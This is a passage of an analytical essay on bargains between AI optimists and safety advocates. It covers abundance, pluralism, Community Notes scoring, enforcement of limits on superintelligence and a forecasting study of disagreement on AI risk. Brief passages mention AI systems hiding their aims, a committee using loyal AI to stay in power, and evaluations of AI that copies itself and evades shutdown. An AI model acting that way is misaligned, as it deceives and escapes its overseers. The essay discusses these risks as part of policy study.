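His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year. In ten years, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400, roughly China's present level. This sixfold increase would be extraordinary, but it is far short of Drexler's thousandfold. With a sixfold increase, the party in the table would attempt a grab if its chance of success were above 76%.

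Amodei doesn't rely on wealth to keep the peace. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health. He proposes an "entente", in which democracies gain a lead in AI by scaling up quickly and denying rivals advanced chips. They would use that lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition. Eventually the coalition's adversaries would do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

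Drexler wants rivals to agree on how to share AI's gains before anyone wins, whereas Amodei wants one side to be ahead when it offers to share them. Such an offer may calm a rival that races because it fears defeat, but it could also tempt an ambitious rival to race, because losing would do it less harm. China's leaders would also have to trust a coalition that aims to outcompete them.

Under Amodei's plan, optimists have to accept that the benefits depend on dealing with the risks first. Safety advocates have to accept that democracies should build powerful AI quickly, which is hard for anyone who thinks the builders can't control it. By 2026, Amodei himself was calling for a slower pace.

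### Abundance in American politics

In *Abundance*, the journalists Klein and Thompson (2025) use the word for something more ordinary. They argue that the United States has chosen scarcity by making it too hard to build homes, clean energy and infrastructure. The median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020. They argue that subsidies don't help much when supply can't grow, because the extra money pushes up prices.

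Klein and Thompson open their book with a scene set in 2050, when AI has made workers so productive that most finish a week's work in a few days without losing pay. Everyone gets a share of the money AI earns, because it was built from people's collective knowledge. The scene depends on the AI being safe and on somebody having arranged the sharing. But in the book's introduction, they warn that new technologies could increase inequality and despair without just policies and institutions. They also say that the abundance they want is "not indiscriminate".

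Their bargain is mainly between progressives and technologists. Progressives would accept faster building and fewer procedural obstacles, and technologists would accept a government that directs investment and ensures the public benefits. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) reports that Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the movement's 2025 conference, said Klein wrote his part of the book to bring progressives and Silicon Valley closer together. Safety advocates get little from this bargain because it was not designed to deal with catastrophe.

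The movement has never agreed on how central AI should be. The Niskanen Center, a think tank that supports it, names housing, energy and transport as its core concerns. By contrast, The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* reports that the 2025 conference devoted about as much of its programme to AI as to housing, and that the movement's main organising body lists AI among its five core policy areas. Kosloff recalled answering "We want nothing to do with that" when asked for the movement's position on AI.

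The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, attributes the interest in AI partly to money from Silicon Valley. It points to a $120 million fund for abundance work, half of it from Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The foundation that runs the fund, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research, so its support is poor evidence that the whole movement serves AI companies. However, some of the conference's sponsors were trade groups that represent those companies.

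The magazine makes a better point about data centres. Local opponents fight them with public hearings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures the abundance movement blames for blocking homes and power lines. Klein and Thompson could reply that they want more of some things and not others, but a law that makes it harder to sue over construction will help both kinds of project unless it makes exceptions.

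By September 2026 AI risk was dividing writers who wanted many of the same reforms. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias (2026), a longtime advocate of building more homes, took the danger seriously and wanted to prevent "a reckless sprint" towards AI that improves itself. A week later, in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, Pethokoukis (2026) blamed an aversion to risk for calls to ban superintelligence permanently. Klein and Thompson's book had named Pethokoukis among the people on the right seeking reforms that would complement theirs. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a separate group, calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book "an extreme proposal" to outlaw AI progress in an article for Reason.

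### Progress with some risk

Some writers on progress accept more of the safety advocates' case. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, sees safety as one of the benefits of progress and agrees that AI carries real risks. Nielsen, the sympathetic critic of d/acc, spent much of 2011 to 2015 working on AI and later doubted whether that had been wise. He now asks how a civilisation can get the most from science while providing enough safety to survive it.

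Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor, has moved some way in the same direction. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) writes that there is "genuine existential risk". Technology leaders have told people that their jobs and perhaps their lives are at stake, and Hoffman argues that these leaders can't then ask the public "to welcome AI on faith". He wants AI to deliver prosperity to everyone.

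Under this version, optimists would treat safety as part of what progress requires and stop dismissing fear of AI as superstition. In return, safety advocates would give up on stopping AI development permanently. People who want a pause of a few years can agree to that, but those who think nobody will ever build superintelligence safely can't. The central question of how much safety is enough also stays open, because somebody who puts the risk of extinction at 0.5% will answer it differently from somebody who puts it at 50%.

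### Whether the promise would be kept

The example above assumes that the party that accepts a tenth receives it. In a real race, whoever controls the strongest AI might be able to take it back. Suppose the party thinks the others will keep their promise with probability q and otherwise leave it with 1. Sharing is then worth 4.6 × q, while racing is still worth 4.1, so even a party with logarithmic values should race unless it is at least 90% sure of receiving its tenth.

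Abundance doesn't create that confidence, because it concerns how much there is, not who controls it. Pethokoukis notes that in the happy ending of *AI 2027*, life becomes unimaginably good while a small committee of company and government figures controls the superintelligence. In the scenario, the committee could use loyal AI systems to stay in power, in which case everyone else would stay rich only as long as it allowed.

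Drexler replies that better defences could make one party's wealth harmless to another. When a country builds weapons for its own protection, its neighbours may see a threat and arm themselves. Truly defensive systems would end this cycle, and he argues that they are possible even between very unequal parties. He calls the subject central to his proposal but leaves it for further work. His argument therefore depends on something very close to d/acc, and Nielsen's doubt that anyone can reliably tell defensive technology from offensive applies to it too.

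### The price of waiting

A promise of great wealth can also make caution look cruel. In an essay on the website of his venture capital firm, a16z, Andreessen called the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, critically describes the reasoning that if a superintelligence would solve all of humanity's problems, building it as fast as possible, whatever resources that takes, becomes a moral imperative. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, not its risks, were driving many political decisions.

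This reasoning leaves out what people could lose if AI is developed carelessly. Suppose AI will make every year of life better by some amount B, and a person expects to live T more years. A year's delay would deprive that person of about B, but extinction would deprive them of about T × B plus the value of the life they would have had without AI. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 1/T, and a smaller cut is enough when B is modest. For someone with 40 years left, the threshold is 1.25 percentage points if AI makes each year twice as good, and it never exceeds 2.5 points, however much AI improves life.

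Greater benefits from AI are thus a weak argument for haste, because they increase what people would lose through extinction as well as through waiting. Age is a better argument, since someone with ten years to live may need a reduction in extinction risk of up to 10 points to justify the wait, and a very ill person may need more. An abundance writer who wants to keep the support of safety advocates should explain this, because a list of future cures alone makes each year of caution look like a loss with no benefit.

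### Who receives the wealth

If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of output would pay for giving everyone on earth ten times today's average income. But the ability to pay has never been enough to ensure that everyone benefits. Output per person in the United States is already more than 35 times that of sub-Saharan Africa, and Amodei points out that many existing treatments still don't reach everyone who needs them. He thinks markets and voters will probably bring new medicines to most people in rich countries, and guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He warns, though, that success is "not guaranteed" and will take a huge effort.

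He is least sure how people will earn a living once AI can do nearly all work more cheaply than they can. He expects a universal basic income to be only a small part of the answer, and thinks nobody has yet described the rest well. O'Neill and colleagues quote the computing pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that AI under capitalism will "make a few people much richer and most people poorer".

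So far, the political response consists only of proposals. In The American Prospect, the congressman Greg Casar calls for a tax on AI now, to create jobs and to establish that AI must work for everyone. Klein argued in a New York Times column that the public benefits won't come automatically and need deliberate investment in data, financing and computing power, according to a machine-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). There is good reason to settle early how AI's benefits are shared, because workers can bargain today while employers need them, and they would lose much of that power if AI could replace them.

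These plans are also mostly American, as Hoffman's title shows. A farmer in Kenya has no vote in American elections and no claim to the proceeds of an American tax on AI. Drexler's bargain would have to include her or her government, but neither is in the race, so those who are have little selfish reason to pay her.

### Status and sacred values

Some of what people fight over does not grow with the economy. If two governments both want to be the strongest in the world, only one can be, even if wealth increases a thousandfold. Drexler proposes ending poverty while preserving everyone's relative position. The billionaires would "remain on top, and build starships", while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who fear losing their rank, but it offers nothing to those who want a higher one, and egalitarians may object to making today's ranking permanent.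 Drexler concedes that a desire for power over other people remains a problem however rich everyone becomes.

Conflicts over religion, ethnicity and old grievances are harder still for abundance to resolve. Drexler thinks competition for resources underlies many of them, but he says its effects would last indefinitely even if the competition ended. Two peoples who claim the same holy city, for example, would both still want it even if each could build another.

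The AI debate includes a conflict of this kind over whether humans must stay in charge. Someone who regards human control as sacred would not give it up for a hundred times today's wealth, and someone who welcomes machine successors would not want the payment. More wealth could let the two groups live apart, but they would still have to agree on who may build what.

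## Proposals for a future with room for many ways of life

Pluralists start with the disagreements that wealth would not settle. They look for conditions under which several futures can exist side by side, instead of one good future that AI optimists and safety advocates could share. Someone who wants to merge with machines and someone who wants to live much as their grandparents did would only have to agree on what each may do to the other.

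### Nozick's framework

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists very different people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of society could be best for all of them. He thinks not, and concludes that utopia should be a framework in which people try out many kinds of community.

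He supports this with a thought experiment in which you can create any community you like, with any members you like, but every member can do the same and leave for a community of their own design. If you design one in which everyone serves you, the others will soon leave. A community lasts only if none of its members can imagine another lasting one that they would prefer. Nobody in it can receive much less than they contribute, because other communities would gain by making them a better offer.

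Nozick admits that in real life moving is costly, some communities will hide the alternatives from their members, and neighbours affect one another. His practical version is a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. A commune within it may forbid private property, as long as its members joined freely and can leave.

He also sorts utopians by what they want from everyone else. Imperialists would force everybody into one way of life. Missionaries hope to persuade everybody but won't use force. Existentialists, in his unusual sense of the word, only want their way of life to exist somewhere, for those who choose it. The framework has room for missionaries and existentialists but not for imperialists.

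Accelerationists should like much of this, since the founders of e/acc also want many experiments and distrust central planners. But they value variety because it lets competition select the most successful arrangements, whereas Nozick's commune may continue for as long as people want to live in it, however little it produces.

### What people would have to agree on

In *Plurality*, written with a community of volunteers, the political economist Glen Weyl and Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, look for a path between techno-libertarianism and central control of AI. In the book's *What is ⿻?*, they define their subject as "technology for collaboration across social difference". They think libertarians and technocrats both make the mistake of seeing only individuals and one social whole, and arguing about how much authority each should have. People belong to many overlapping groups,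 such as a church, a profession, a city and a language community. This is a problem for Nozick, because someone who belongs to six groups can't easily move to a community that suits all six.

Weyl and Tang compare differences between people to fuel, because differences can cause conflict or be put to productive use. They hope for what mathematicians call supermodularity, where two parties create more together than the sum of what they create apart. If a biologist could produce 3 units of something alone, a programmer 4, and the two together 12, collaborating adds 5 units. But collaboration tends to make people more alike, which leaves less difference to draw on next time. In Plurality's *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, Weyl and Tang therefore want societies to keep creating new differences.

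Advocates of plurality refuse to set one measure of social welfare in advance, because people who connect with very different people usually discover that their first idea of the good was wrong. This is sensible advice for designing a town meeting, but it helps less with irreversible decisions, such as whether to build a superintelligence. In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), Buterin adds a practical reason to rethink older ideas of freedom. Modern information technology gives power to the people who receive it, but its makers can keep exercising power through it long after the sale.

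The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, pays more attention to irreversible decisions. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines its title as an intermediate stage from which a society is well placed to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. MacAskill thinks humanity can prepare in the same way as a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but can see that a good education keeps options open. He rejects utopianism because every generation's idea of a perfect society has appalled its descendants. He also rejects solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to rank them.

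MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever their other goals. He looks for the equivalent for whole societies, and his provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He would add conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

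An optimist and a safety advocate could both sign this list, but it has no rule for cases where two of its items conflict. MacAskill asks whether people should speed up AI to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, but his essay leaves the answer for later. His other work makes the pluralism look temporary. MacAskill argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target, according to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026). If so, a world that let every community go its own way forever would mostly miss it. MacAskill wants many ways of life to survive for now so that people can compare them and learn, whereas Nozick would be content if people never agreed on how to live.

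In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that people will ever agree on one ethics. They think much research on AI alignment rests on the unstated assumption that rational people with enough time and information would do so. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which a geometer can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the convergence axiom, the main question changes from how to align AI with human values to "How can we live together?"

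Their answer takes its image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing a huge patchwork quilt. Communities are the patches, and courts, customs, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches. People can obey a judge they disagree with because they accept the procedure. For AI, Leibo and colleagues propose four principles:

- Systems should know the context they are working in.
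- Communities should be able to shape how their own systems behave.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Many overlapping authorities should govern them, from users and app developers to regulators.

A company that trains a general model would keep basic safety limits on it, and others would adapt it within those limits. A comedy writer's assistant could then make jokes that would be out of place on a technical support line.

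The quilt is a more convincing picture of disagreement about values than of disagreement about the odds of catastrophe. Leibo and colleagues extend their doubt to facts, arguing that each society has its own standards of evidence. They may be right about how people come to believe things, but whether a given superintelligence would kill everyone does not depend on any community's customs. They take the danger of extinction seriously and argue that preventing it needs cooperation among people who disagree about what is worth preserving and who should bear the burden. Somebody has to commit before knowing that others will, and everybody is tempted to leave the burden to others. Both problems would remain even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk.

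Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a d/acc scenario for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technology. They interviewed Buterin, Weyl and others, and tried to make a pluralist future concrete because they thought the idea had stayed abstract. In the scenario, neighbourhoods run solar power and batteries that earn money from the main grid and can disconnect from it during a failure. Local farms supplement large-scale agriculture, and scientists divide their time between universities, open-source projects and prediction markets. Petrini and Erkers also list a drawback they call "Resilience Inequality", in which rich communities can get through a long blackout and poor ones can't.

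A reader familiar with the engineering replied that batteries are still far too expensive for several days of storage and that growing food under artificial light wastes energy. A town could solve these ordinary technical problems or buy from elsewhere. Inequality between communities matters more for pluralism, because a community that can't supply its own electricity has to accept the terms of one that can, however many ways of life the law permits.

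### How Community Notes finds agreement

Pluralists need ways to discover what opposed groups both accept. The most widely used is Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and other volunteers rate them. The system selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because simple majority voting would let the side with more volunteers publish whatever it liked.

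Each rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The core model predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generously the user rates in general. The user's position on a scale of opinion is f_u, which the program infers from how people rate, not from anything they declare. In practice the scale often resembles the political left and right. The note's position on the same scale is f_n. When user and note lean the same way, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's support that shared viewpoint can't explain.

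The program chooses the numbers that minimize the prediction error plus a penalty for large values. The published penalty is 0.15 times the square of each i (and of μ), but only 0.03 times the square of each f, so the program explains ratings by viewpoint first. In the basic version, a note appears publicly if i_n reaches 0.40 and the note's slant is not too strong. X has since added further models and checks.

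The table shows four notes, with μ fixed at 0.2, users of average generosity, and two groups of raters at +1 and −1 on the scale. The calculation applies the penalties to each rating.

| Share of group A who find it helpful | Share of group B | Who rated it | Plain average | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | no ratings | A only | 90% | 0.11 | no |
| 90% | 10% | 90 from A, 10 from B | 82% | 0.23 | no |
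| 90% | 60% | 50 from each | 75% | 0.48 | yes |
| 70% | 70% | 50 from each | 70% | 0.43 | yes |

The two notes with the highest averages stay hidden. In the first row, approval is 0.7 above the baseline, and because of the penalties, the program attributes five times as much of that to viewpoint as to the note itself. The last two notes pass because people on both sides liked them, even though fewer people liked them overall.

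The system helps when a note appears, but most proposed notes are never published. In a 2025 study of about 40,000 posts, Slaughter, Peytavin, Ugander and Saveski found that attaching a note cut later reposts by a little under half. Reposts over a post's whole life fell by only about an eighth, because most sharing happens before the note appears. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, an American research group, reported in 2025 that more than 90% of some 1.7 million proposed notes had never become public. Many were probably poor, so the share of good corrections that went unpublished may be smaller.

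Community Notes has a harder limitation in the disputes that pluralists care about. A 2025 study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti of notes across 13 countries concluded that the system correctly identifies each country's main political divide but, by design, fails to moderate the most polarising content. In simulations published the same year, Truong and colleagues found that coordinated bad raters making up 5 to 20% of all raters could suppress a chosen helpful note. Requiring agreement across groups gives each group something close to a veto, which a determined minority can use.

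Another tool, pol.is, suits people who want to reach a decision together. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's, but they can't reply, which leaves little room for quarrels. The software groups participants by how they vote and looks for statements that every group tends to support. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 10% in another scores 0.09, while one with 70% in both scores 0.49. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests Community Notes for hostile settings and pol.is for reasonably cooperative ones.

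Taiwan used pol.is in 2015 to find common ground on regulating Uber, and the government adopted much of the result. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used it to discuss their area's future, and at least 80% of voters agreed on more than 2,000 statements. The participants chose to take part, and agreeing that a town needs more restaurants requires little sacrifice from anyone. The Kentucky discussion is good evidence that people in a divided country share more local goals than their politics suggests, but it provides little evidence about disputes in which one side has to give something up, such as whether a company may train a more powerful model.

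Pol.is and Community Notes also find only agreement that already exists. They could help optimists and safety advocates discover, for example, that both want secure hospitals, but a statement on who may build superintelligence would probably divide the two groups and be left out of the results.

### Refuges from whoever wins

Buterin wants to limit what the winner can do in conflicts that nobody can settle. In March 2026 he proposed that Ethereum be part of a family of "sanctuary technologies", free open-source tools that let people live, work, talk and manage their money in ways that outside pressure can't easily disrupt. He wanted to "reduce the stakes of the war in heaven" by preventing total victory. Ten days later the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, published a 38-page mandate along the same lines. It includes a "walkaway test" of whether Ethereum could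 keep running if the foundation disappeared.

The sanctuary idea extends the original d/acc essay's link between defence and freedom, but it is less ambitious. Speeding up defence is supposed to make everybody safer, whereas a sanctuary only has to protect the people who go there. The idea got a friendly hearing on the a16z podcast, run by the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). Accelerationists can support open-source tools without conceding anything about extinction risk.

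Buterin's examples include Starlink, the messaging service Signal, Community Notes and open-weight models that run on a user's own machine. Christopher Allen, who works on digital identity, objects in an article for Blockchain Commons that some of these depend on somebody else's goodwill. One company owns Starlink, and Signal requires a phone number. Allen argues that Buterin has named a goal, but that people still need an architecture that keeps working when the owner changes their mind. This criticism is fair and also applies to Community Notes, because X publishes the code but decides whether to run it.

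Sanctuaries of this kind are mostly digital. They could protect a dissident's messages or savings from a government with powerful AI, but they would not stop that government from cutting off food or electricity. They also would not protect anyone from an engineered virus or a superintelligence trying to take the land.

### Merging with AI

Buterin's hope for superintelligence is still that people and machines will gradually merge, as his first essay proposed. *d/acc* adds steps between today's AI tools and brain-computer interfaces, such as virtual reality and sensors that read signals from the muscles. He also values brain-computer interfaces because they could let people share thoughts and intentions in much more detail than speech allows, a goal that overlaps with Weyl and Tang's hopes for collaboration.

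Merging humans with machines is meant to end the argument over which should be in charge, since the two would no longer be separate. It might appeal both to accelerationists who welcome a new form of intelligence and to safety advocates who want a person involved in each decision.

Competition is the main difficulty. Suppose a human and an AI together take 11 minutes to make a decision, 10 for the person's thinking and 1 for the AI's. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the pair needs 10.01 minutes and the AI alone needs 0.01, so the AI goes from being 11 times faster without the person to about a thousand times faster. A better interface would shorten the person's 10 minutes, but the person would still need time to think. Companies and armies that compete on speed would be tempted to drop the person, and it would be hard to tell whether those that kept one had left that person in control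 or only kept them for show.

The plan could still work if rules stop people from building AI that operates without a human, or if customers prefer slower but more trustworthy decisions. It then depends on enforcement, as the rest of pluralism does. It also needs to protect people who decline to merge, because they would be as far behind merged people as unmerged humans would be behind the machines.

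### Someone who wants machines to succeed humanity

Pluralism can include people who want machine civilisations if they are what Nozick called existential utopians, who would be happy for those civilisations to flourish somewhere, perhaps on other planets, while humans stayed on Earth. It has no place for imperialist utopians who think machines should replace humans everywhere, and a pluralist would have to stop them by force.

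Even if communities coexist peacefully, one can come to dominate another by growing faster, without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose humans and machines each start with half of all resources, and the machines' resources grow by 3% a year while the humans' stay constant. After a century the machines would have 95% of the total. Nozick's state would have no grounds to intervene, because the machines would not have stolen anything. The humans would be no poorer than before, as the abundance writers reply, but they would be at the mercy of a much more powerful neighbour.

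Leibo and colleagues say that no patch should grow so dominant that it threatens the whole quilt, and they treat an AI that seeks power as another case of the old danger that some group will seize control. In practice this means limiting how large a successful community may become. People who think expansion is the whole point of intelligence oppose that limit.

### Someone who wants no superintelligence at all

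A pluralist bargain that lets communities choose whether to live with superintelligence would satisfy only some of the people who reject it. Those who think that living with superior machines would make human effort meaningless can join a community without them, much as the Amish do without cars. But a separate community is no answer for people who expect a superintelligence to kill everybody, because it would kill them there too.

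The optimist has the reverse problem, because a worldwide ban would apply to every community and forbid what some of them most want to do. Pluralism usually protects people by separating them. Separation doesn't work for either side here, since a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat the safety advocate's aim, and a ban has to apply everywhere to be effective.

MacAskill's viatopia, a society that keeps its options open and its risk of catastrophe very low, suggests a compromise. Such a society would postpone superintelligence until it understood the danger, but would not renounce it forever. An optimist who expects to live long enough to see superintelligence might accept a delay with an end date, and a safety advocate who thinks the problem is solvable might accept building it eventually. People who believe nobody will ever build it safely would think the delay only postpones the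 catastrophe. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as "very low" risk, which would bring them back to their estimates of how likely catastrophe is.

### A community whose experiment endangers the others

Many people who are neither successionists nor opponents of all AI might run a dangerous experiment because they think it is safe. Pluralism makes this more likely. If 100 communities each run an experiment with a 0.1% yearly chance of a worldwide catastrophe, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year, even though each community could honestly call its own risk tiny. In Nozick's account, the freedom to leave protects people from a bad community, but it can't protect them from a worldwide catastrophe.

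Nozick argues that people may forbid an activity that endangers them, but must compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. In his example, the law stops someone with epilepsy from driving, and the other drivers, who are safer as a result, should cover the cost of taxis. By the same reasoning, the rest of the world could forbid a country from building superintelligence and guarantee it a share of the benefits if somebody eventually builds one safely.

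The principle also limits what people could extort. Nozick ties compensation to the loss of ordinary activities that nearly everyone else may pursue, and training the world's most powerful AI is not an ordinary activity. A country could therefore claim help with medicine or energy that a ban had delayed, but it couldn't demand a fortune by threatening to build such an AI. A pluralist can thus support a ban without abandoning pluralism, if the danger is serious enough to count as harm to others. Optimists who put the risk of extinction near zero will deny that the danger is that serious.

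### Who would enforce the boundaries

Each of these cases ends with somebody stopping somebody else. Nozick gives the job to a state with a near monopoly on force. Leibo and colleagues list coercion among their stitches, and cite the US federal government's enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling. The example shows that people can live under a rule they hate. It also shows a central power overriding local ways of life for good reasons, and a pluralist has to justify doing so each time.

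An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, describes two bad outcomes. Either corporations and authoritarian states alone control extremely powerful AI, or everybody has it without guardrails and some uses cause massive harm. Pluralists want to avoid both by dividing the enforcer's power among several bodies, an arrangement Leibo and colleagues call polycentric governance, which makes the rule by which those bodies vote very important.

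Suppose five independent bodies watch for dangerous projects. Each would act against a real danger 60% of the time and try to use its power against a harmless rival 5% of the time.

| Who must agree before anyone can shut a project down | Real danger stopped | Harmless rival shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 99% | 23% |
| Any three | 68% | 0.1% |
| All five | 8% | almost never |

A rule that makes it hard for enforcers to abuse communities also makes it hard for them to protect communities from each other. Better information would ease this conflict. If each body recognised a real danger 90% of the time, the rule of three would stop 99% of real dangers, and abuse would stay as rare as before. But the bodies may not be independent. If the same powerful government or company could pressure three of them, the rule would offer little protection.

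Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that might supply such information without general surveillance. A trusted AI intermediary would inspect a laboratory's secrets but be able to report only whether the laboratory was keeping its side of a deal. A country could then accept inspections without revealing its designs to a rival. Neutral AI adjudicators would settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Both sides would need to verify that the intermediary was neutral, which is difficult because a few companies train nearly all of the strongest models and AI systems can hide their aims.

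An accurate report doesn't stop anyone, though. Once a community has an unmatched superintelligence, no court or coalition could make that community obey, and an enforcer strong enough to do so would itself dominate the other communities. Enforcement therefore has to happen before the superintelligence exists, at the chip factories and data centres, which leads pluralists to something like Buterin's soft pause. This would give a central authority the narrow power to forbid one kind of project in a few hundred large buildings, with no say over how people worshipped, farmed or educated their children.

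The enforcers' power would stay narrow only while superintelligence needed large data centres, but researchers keep finding methods that get more out of each chip. If a dangerous system could one day run on a home computer, the enforcers would have to watch homes. A pluralist would then have to choose between letting a neighbour run such a system and accepting something close to Bostrom's "freedom tag", a wearable device for constant surveillance.

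## What happens when the two sides argue it out

Almost every bargain described so far depends on how dangerous the parties think advanced AI is. Pluralists can justify stopping a neighbour's project only if it threatens other people, and optimists will accept a worldwide pause only if they think the world may need one. If argument could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer, these bargains would be much easier to reach. Since 2022 people have tried to do this in a forecasting tournament, in weeks of supervised discussion, on podcasts, in a joint article and in a lecture hall.

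### A test for a changed mind

Debates often end with the speakers saying that they agree on more than they expected. This doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, because they may have agreed all along without knowing it. A committed adherent counts as persuaded only if their answer to the same question is closer to the other side's after the exchange than before. Even then, the change may have come from news they followed during a long discussion. A comparison group that took no part would help separate the effect of the discussion from that of the news, but none of the exchanges below had one.

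The choice of question also matters, because people can change their estimate of the risk without changing which laws they favour, and vice versa.

### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the 2022 tournament behind Clancy's estimates of pandemic risk. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested afterwards that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

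The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people, more time and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls this an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

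The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for events that might settle their disagreement.

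The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for a million years.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
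| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their mean moved slightly away from the concerned group's. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only one gave a reason that sounds like something learned in the argument, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Three said they had changed because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

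Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well in a survey at the end. Sceptics argued that extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The concerned group stressed how fast AI was improving, how little anyone knew about aligning it and how competition was making companies careless.

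A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's first point, that survival would also require many things to go right. If five independent things each have a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction needs all five, but about 97% if survival does. People can therefore agree on every step and still reach opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome they treat as the default. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans.

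Another reader took the result as strong evidence against the concerned group's view, because a good argument should have persuaded people with such a good record of prediction. The record is good, but it mostly covers events less than two years ahead. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025.

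The study is small, and a major funder of AI safety research paid for it. Its sceptics were not accelerationists. Several called themselves worried about AI, and one said that "a 1% risk is a high risk". So the study tested whether people could agree on the odds of catastrophe, not whether someone who opposes all restraint would come to accept some. The version published in Risk Analysis, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle.

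### Events that would change their minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible events by 2030 that might settle part of the dispute. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened. The table gives group medians for eight of these events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
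|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
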